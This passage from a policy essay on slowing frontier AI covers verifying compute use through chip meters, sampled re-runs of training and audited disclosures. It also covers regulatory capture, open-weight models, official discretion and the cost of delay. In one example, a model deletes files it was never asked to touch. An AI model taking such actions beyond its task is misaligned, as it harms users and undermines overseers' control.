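Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which allows a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that such small circuits leave too little room for protection against tampering. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all data entering and leaving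 the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but its security depends on a single component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Neither design had a working prototype in April. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the chips and another four years for them to spread widely enough. The estimate for spread may be too long, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that putting meters in every new chip would cover most of the stock's computing power within two years. But the chips without meters would still have far more computing power than a frontier training run needs.

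### Telling training from inference

In a training run, large numbers of chips exchange data almost constantly, while a finished model can use a small group of chips to answer each user. Software can use such differences to sort jobs by type, at least when nobody is trying to disguise them.

Correctly labeling a workload as training or inference is less informative than it used to be. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so a data center that runs only inference may still be contributing to a training run. Ansari expects training and inference to become harder to separate.

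Another approach is to make some buildings unsuitable for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with links 4,000 times slower. These links would still be fast enough to serve a text-only model to its users, and an inspector could check them by sight. But developers are learning to train with much less communication between computers. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are a fortieth the size of the 400-billion-parameter example, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

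### Re-running a sample of the training

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run after it has finished. As Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would save a snapshot of the model's parameters from time to time and compute a hash of it, a short string of characters that changes completely if any part of the snapshot changes. The software would then store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust, so the developer could not rewrite its records without detection.

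Inspectors would later choose some chips at random and ask the developer to account for their snapshots. To test the account, they could rerun the training from one snapshot with the same data and code and check whether it produced the next snapshot.

Sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the chips did something the developer hasn't declared, and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

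chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an undeclared project uses 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips. Checking 300 chips would catch it 95 percent of the time. The same would be true if the project used 10,000 of a million chips. If it used only 0.1 percent of the chips, 300 checks would catch it 26 percent of the time.

The re-running is harder than the statistics. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order they add them, so two runs of the same computation may not match exactly even if nobody cheated, and inspectors need to know how large a mismatch to accept. They also need access to the model and its data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but Shavit thought them too inefficient for training on this scale. He suggested that both sides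 run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust. He left the design of a secure and efficient procedure to future work, and the survey still rates the idea as needing research.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Even a perfect re-run shows only that the training happened as described, not its purpose. Larsen and Dean try to establish the purpose from the company's own records, through what they call verified compute allocation disclosures.

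The company first logs every job. Each entry includes the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and who started the job. For research, the entry also includes the code and data. For inference, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent, so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated jobs back to its start.

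The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion rates affect the share of compute each use appears to take. If a company does its research on 60,000 older chips and serves customers with 40,000 newer ones, research takes 43 percent of the compute when a newer chip counts as two older ones, but 33 percent when it counts as three. Either rate might be defensible, because chips differ in memory and connections as well as speed. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish the rates they use.

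Next, AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company separately estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute, from those it classified as something other than capability research. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description.

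An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean would put it in the company's SB 53 framework at first, and later somewhere with more legal liability, such as its financial disclosures. They expect executives and directors who could get into trouble for a false figure to check their staff more carefully.

Larsen and Dean consider this basic version too weak to enforce a slowdown, because a company under a cap has much more reason to mislead its auditor. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under a cap. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent. It would have 40 percent more research compute than the cap allows, and on the square-root assumption its research would run about 18 percent faster than intended. That is still far slower than at the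 64 percent in their example. However, no company has yet tested the design in a real audit, and Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

### Why the labels are the weakest step

An auditor can compare chip-hours with electricity bills, rental contracts and suppliers' records, but no instrument measures what a piece of research is for. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability research precisely. Lifland and colleagues expect regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, partly because companies know more than regulators do and partly because most research is probably a mixture of both. For example, a team that trains a model to stop deleting files it was never asked to touch makes the model both safer and a better product.

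Larsen and Dean's definition counts all such cases as capability research. This leaves less room for cheating, but it also counts a good deal of safety work against the cap, and a company close to its limit might drop the safety projects that also improve its models. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside it improves capabilities much. That standard is sensible, but applying it takes the same kind of judgement, and often nobody knows how useful an experiment will be until it is over.

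Lifland and colleagues consider an alternative to making companies publish their safety work. Auditors would estimate how much a company would gain by using the results in its best models, and the required amount of safety research would be adjusted to match. The auditors would need to know nearly as much about frontier research as the people they audit.

### Checking inside one country

Besides measurements, a domestic regulator can use documents that courts order a company to produce and reports from its employees. Lifland and colleagues think that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify a company's use of compute if the penalties were harsh, though they would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Several engineers would probably have to keep quiet about a large false entry in the logs, and any of them could report it.

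Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs these same checks. To enforce a waiting period for new models, for example, auditors must know that no internal job is using the new model and that the company has no computing they can't see. This seems right, and it means that choosing a waiting period alone, without a cap on research, wouldn't reduce inspection much.

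The supply of auditors is a more immediate problem. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California's legislators have passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. An investigator that relies on the company it is investigating for resources is not fully independent, even if both are honest.

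People with the right knowledge are scarce too, and they change jobs. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. SB 27 would not start independent checks until October 2028, 18 months after its cap, so at first California would again rely on companies' own figures.

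### Checking a rival

Neither the United States nor China could take the other's laboratories to court, and whistleblowers would be at much greater risk. Each country would also suspect the other of tampering with any chip or meter it had made or could access.

Ansari finds that the methods best suited to a treaty, such as built-in meters and re-running samples of a computation, are among the least developed. They might take six to eight years or more to build and spread, and the concentration of chipmaking that would let governments impose them could be gone sometime between 2032 and 2036. Ansari's September survey covers 20 ways to govern the use of finished models. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a capable state that is running the model and wants to cheat.

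The protection doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari compares it to nuclear inspection, which aims to make tampering leave traces that an inspector can find. A government might defeat the safeguards on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be hugely expensive and hard to hide. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, tries to do without chips that both sides trust. Simple devices on a data centre's network links would send the other country only hashes of the traffic. That country could later pick hashes at random and have the original traffic checked in a sealed facility on the site, where each side uses its own computers. The draft leaves aside how to find undeclared data centres.

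According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), countries can already check how much compute is used and how it is allocated, or will soon be able to. This claim is more convincing for the amount than for the allocation. Checking how compute is split between training and serving might also be feasible, but telling safety research from capability research requires someone to read the research.

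An essay in AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's laboratories, question staff, and read code, messages and computing records without being able to change them. Much of the equipment is already in place, because companies log their experiments and, according to the essay, most record employees' screens. The essay notes that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. It argues that the loss of trade secrets would be tolerable because states can steal most of them anyway.

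The essay makes a good case that a slowdown needn't wait for new hardware. Its weak point is secrecy, because counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, whereas a rival could learn how to build the next model from a laboratory's research logs. Theft would give the rival less of this information, and more slowly, than open access would. Inspectors inside the known laboratories also wouldn't see a project somewhere else, so the plan still needs a nearly complete count of chips.

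Some AI companies and researchers are interested in solving these problems jointly. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) examine methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They find that some methods are more mature than others, and call for research that both countries can trust.

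Better verification tools might mainly make an agreement cheaper to keep. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Methods that could show what the chips were doing would let their owners turn them back on.

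## Costs to competition, privacy and the spread of power

Different rules have different drawbacks. Inspectors who can see what a company's chips are doing can also see its trade secrets, and an official who can switch chips off has power over everyone who needs them. Critics of compute regulation often list these drawbacks alongside weaker competition and delayed medical cures, without saying which rules cause which. A law that makes developers publish a safety framework, for example, delays very few cures. The table shows roughly where each drawback comes from.

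| | Thresholds | Access controls | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Low if small developers are exempt; higher if releases need approval | High for anyone refused chips | High for newcomers, if the cap is on the research share |
| Open-weight models | High if duties continue after release | Low | Low |
| Concentration of power | Low, unless officials approve releases | High | Depends on officials' discretion |
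| Privacy and trade secrets | Low | Medium | High |
| Delayed benefits | Low | High in countries refused chips | High |

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. For a $200 million investment, that is about $140,000 to $2.7 million. The estimate was based on the strictest duties then under negotiation. The figures are useful only as an order of magnitude, because the Act wasn't final and The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules.

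Much of the work of compliance costs about the same whatever the size of the company, so a small developer pays proportionally more. Renting enough H100s for a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $1.8 billion at $2 an hour for each chip, and a compliance bill of $5 million would be only 0.3 percent of that. The table applies an invented bill of $5 million a year to the three invented developers.

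| | Yearly research spending | Bill as a share of research | Chip rental for its best model | Bill as a share of rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $12 billion | 0.04% | $110 million | 4% |
| Birch | $1.2 billion | 0.4% | $280 million | 2% |
| Cedar | $90 million | 6% | $22 million | 22% |

The Center for Data Innovation calls burdens like Cedar's a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The kind of spending test that answers most of Sacks's objection also removes this burden. Similarly, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that even the European code's most intensive requirements were mostly feasible for big companies, though he had other complaints about the draft.

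Waiting for approval can cost a developer far more than the paperwork does. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 17 weeks, a four-week wait uses up almost a quarter of it. The loss is smaller if domestic rivals have to wait too, because they then catch up later, but foreign rivals wouldn't have to wait.

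### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this charge against Amodei's September plan. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

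Karpf's best argument concerns the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what the staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects the result to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

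Defenders of frontier regulation reply that the duties fall on the incumbents. Start-ups have no duties under a company-based rule like the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), so the rule can't protect incumbents by burdening start-ups with paperwork.

This answers only one version of the charge. A large company can also gain an advantage over other large companies if the law requires practices the company already follows. Karpf says that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's own testing and auditing practices on the whole industry, and the complaint has some merit. California's SB 53 also turned existing industry practice into law.

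There is also evidence against this. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait, which would restrict Anthropic more than its own 14-day wait does. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the plan to cost it much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though.

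Karpf also goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. In any case, the charge is a reason for stronger public enforcement, and Karpf himself cites the view that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

To make evaluators more independent, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors, but these rules would restrict their own profession.

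### Who gains from a slower pace

Which companies gain from pacing depends on its form. Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, and limits on how much progress they may make in a given time. Input limits appeal to companies that are better at selling AI than at inventing it, while companies whose main advantage is research have more to lose. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, which Leicht says would not surprise cynics, given Meta's record.

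Leicht thinks pacing might also benefit the industry as a whole. If progress frightens politicians who have no careful way to slow it, they may shut a laboratory or take control of who can build AI. Slower progress makes such a crackdown less likely and gives people who defend computer systems time to catch up before an open version of a model like Mythos appears.

A cap on the share of compute used for research is especially hard on newcomers. Alder could move its chips from research to paying customers, but Birch earns only $10 million a year and has few customers. If Birch uses 90 percent of its compute for research, a 15 percent cap would cut its research compute sixfold, compared with 4.3-fold for a company that starts at 64 percent. Birch would have to rent out the chips it could no longer use for research or leave them idle. A limit on the size of training runs, by contrast, holds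 back the leaders and lets others catch up.

Less competition might even make AI safer. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which restricting compute doesn't always help. When there are few companies, more resources can let them work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The result is theoretical, and a government that acted on it would be deliberately entrenching a few companies.

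### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Many duties in frontier law assume that, after release, the developer can still watch for misuse, cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can't do any of this reliably, because the copies run on other people's computers, and it may learn of a serious incident only from the news.

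The European code partly allows for this. According to the think tank interface, the code's transparency chapter exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Smaller projects therefore avoid the documentation requirements, but the most capable open models must still meet the safety duties, which fit open models worst.

Duties that apply before release would suit these models better. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so its developer could first test it with the safeguards removed, as a malicious user would run it, and use the results to decide whether to publish. The rule would be strict for a model that could help someone make a pathogen but would not restrict most others.

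Discouraging open models altogether would sacrifice major benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the model's parameters, and a university can adapt it to a language that large companies neglect.

In July 2026, almost every major technology company signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but was worried about their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks, according to Willison. Both sides had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

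### Power over who gets compute

Any official who can grant or refuse compute can favour allies, punish critics or keep the chips for a government project. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models suggest how officials might use this power, although those controls applied to finished models rather than compute. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that from 12 June the controls barred everyone except US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those barred included foreign employees of American companies and people defending allied countries against cyberattacks.

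Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of pre-approved American organisations, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. The White House had earlier refused to let Anthropic add more companies to Project Glasswing, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Officials were therefore deciding which companies could use the best tool for finding flaws in their own software.

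The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system that the administration ran in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Ten days before the June ban, the president had signed an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing. Even if no official acted corruptly, a company that doesn't know the criteria for approval has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

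The danger comes mostly from officials' discretion. A published compute threshold applies to every developer above it, and a cap of 15 percent for all covered companies gives officials no way to favour one of them. Lifland and colleagues think rules based on an official's assessment of each company's risk would be ideal if the government ran them well, but that subjective judgements make such rules more vulnerable to malice and incompetence. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it is useful partly because it leaves officials less to decide. Access controls that require a separate decision on each buyer do not have this advantage.

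Leaving companies unregulated also concentrates power. Five cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a handful of developers use models that nobody outside the company has seen. If AI research keeps accelerating at those developers, a few executives will make decisions that affect everyone and have to explain them only to their investors. Voters can remove a government and courts can overturn its orders, but a company is limited by competition, which would limit it much less if its AI systems had put it far ahead.

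Requiring companies to disclose information reduces their power and adds little to the government's, so people who worry about the power of either should be able to support it. A licensing body is harder to judge, because it can restrain companies, but an administration can also use that power for its own ends. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court would reduce that risk.

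Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly might be well suited to deciding how much delay is worth accepting, but it seems less suited to adjusting a cap every quarter. Some government would also still have to enforce its decisions.

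### Countries and universities with little compute

Countries other than the United States and China share about 18 percent of the world's AI compute. Thresholds hardly affect countries and universities with so little compute, because they rarely train models large enough to reach them, but access controls can hurt them badly. For example, the quotas in the repealed AI Diffusion Framework would have applied to many countries that posed no threat.

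Most caps wouldn't affect universities, but MIRI's draft treaty would. Its 16-chip limit would apply to university departments, and its ban on research into better training methods would stop some academic projects.

Governments can also use compute to spread power. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development across and within countries as a possible use of compute policy. Programmes that give academics computing time cost far less than matching a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the value of OpenAI's compute alone at more than $15 billion. Academics need far less compute than that to test other people's models, but they need the developers' permission or an open-weight model.

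### What monitoring reveals

Cloud companies already record their customers' chip use, so the new privacy risk comes from giving those records to a government. If the companies had to report only customers that used at least 10²⁵ operations in a year, about what 1,070 H100s perform running continuously, the reports would include almost no private individuals.

Commercial secrets are more exposed. If a customer's use rises from 2,000 chips to 50,000, anyone who sees the hourly records can guess that a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be. A quarterly total, sent only after the customer crosses the threshold, reveals much less, and the regulator can still use it to decide whom to question.

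Enforcing a cap requires more intrusive checks, because an auditor has to find out what the research is for. Larsen and Dean limit the exposure by keeping the detailed logs inside the company and publishing mainly the share of compute that goes to each use. Still, a rival that knew a company used 64 percent of its compute for research could estimate the amount by multiplying that share by an outside estimate of the company's total capacity. The published descriptions of sampled projects might reveal more.

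Auditors in other industries handle similar secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, and the public would get an edited report. These methods should work against ordinary leaks but offer less protection when the auditor answers to a rival government.

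### The price of delay

People will die of diseases that faster AI progress might have cured in time. Amodei, who expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nonetheless wants to slow down, because he thinks the reduction in risk is worth more. His reasoning can be written as a comparison. A delay saves more lives than it costs if:

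reduction in the chance of disaster × deaths in the disaster > years of delay × lives that AI would save each year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine and add $5 trillion a year to the world economy. At $10 million per life, the extra output is worth 500,000 lives, so a one-year delay would lose the equivalent of 5.5 million lives. The table compares this with the number of lives the delay would save in expectation.

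| Deaths in the disaster | Delay lowers its chance by | Expected lives saved | More than 5.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 percentage point | 80 million | Yes |
| 8 billion | 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | No |
| 10 million | 10 percentage points | 1 million | No |
| 10 million | 1 percentage point | 100,000 | No |

If the disaster would kill everyone, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance by at least 0.07 percentage points. The medical benefits could be much larger if Amodei is right. If AI saved 30 million lives a year, roughly half of all who die, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 0.4 points. Even this sixfold increase in the benefit leaves the break-even point below one percentage point. Informed people disagree by far more than that about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, so when everyone's life is at stake, whether the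 delay is worthwhile depends mainly on the size of that reduction.

The smaller the disaster, the more a delay must reduce its chance to be worthwhile. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the reduction would have to be 55 percentage points. Preventing an event at California's legal threshold, just over 50 deaths, could never justify a year's delay by itself. The case for a cap therefore depends on disasters far larger than those that trigger duties under the state laws. Disclosure rules need less justification because they cause so little delay.

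The harm from a delay also depends on its form. Under a share cap, doctors and scientists could make more use of existing models while they waited for better ones. If clinical trials are already the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI would delay new treatments by less than a year.

The reduction in risk could also be zero or negative. A year's delay may achieve nothing if nobody uses it for safety research or better defences, and a slowdown that gives the lead to a more careless developer could make a disaster more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on the reduction. But a government that refuses to estimate it still has to decide whether to slow down, and either decision implies a view about whether the reduction is large enough to justify the costs.
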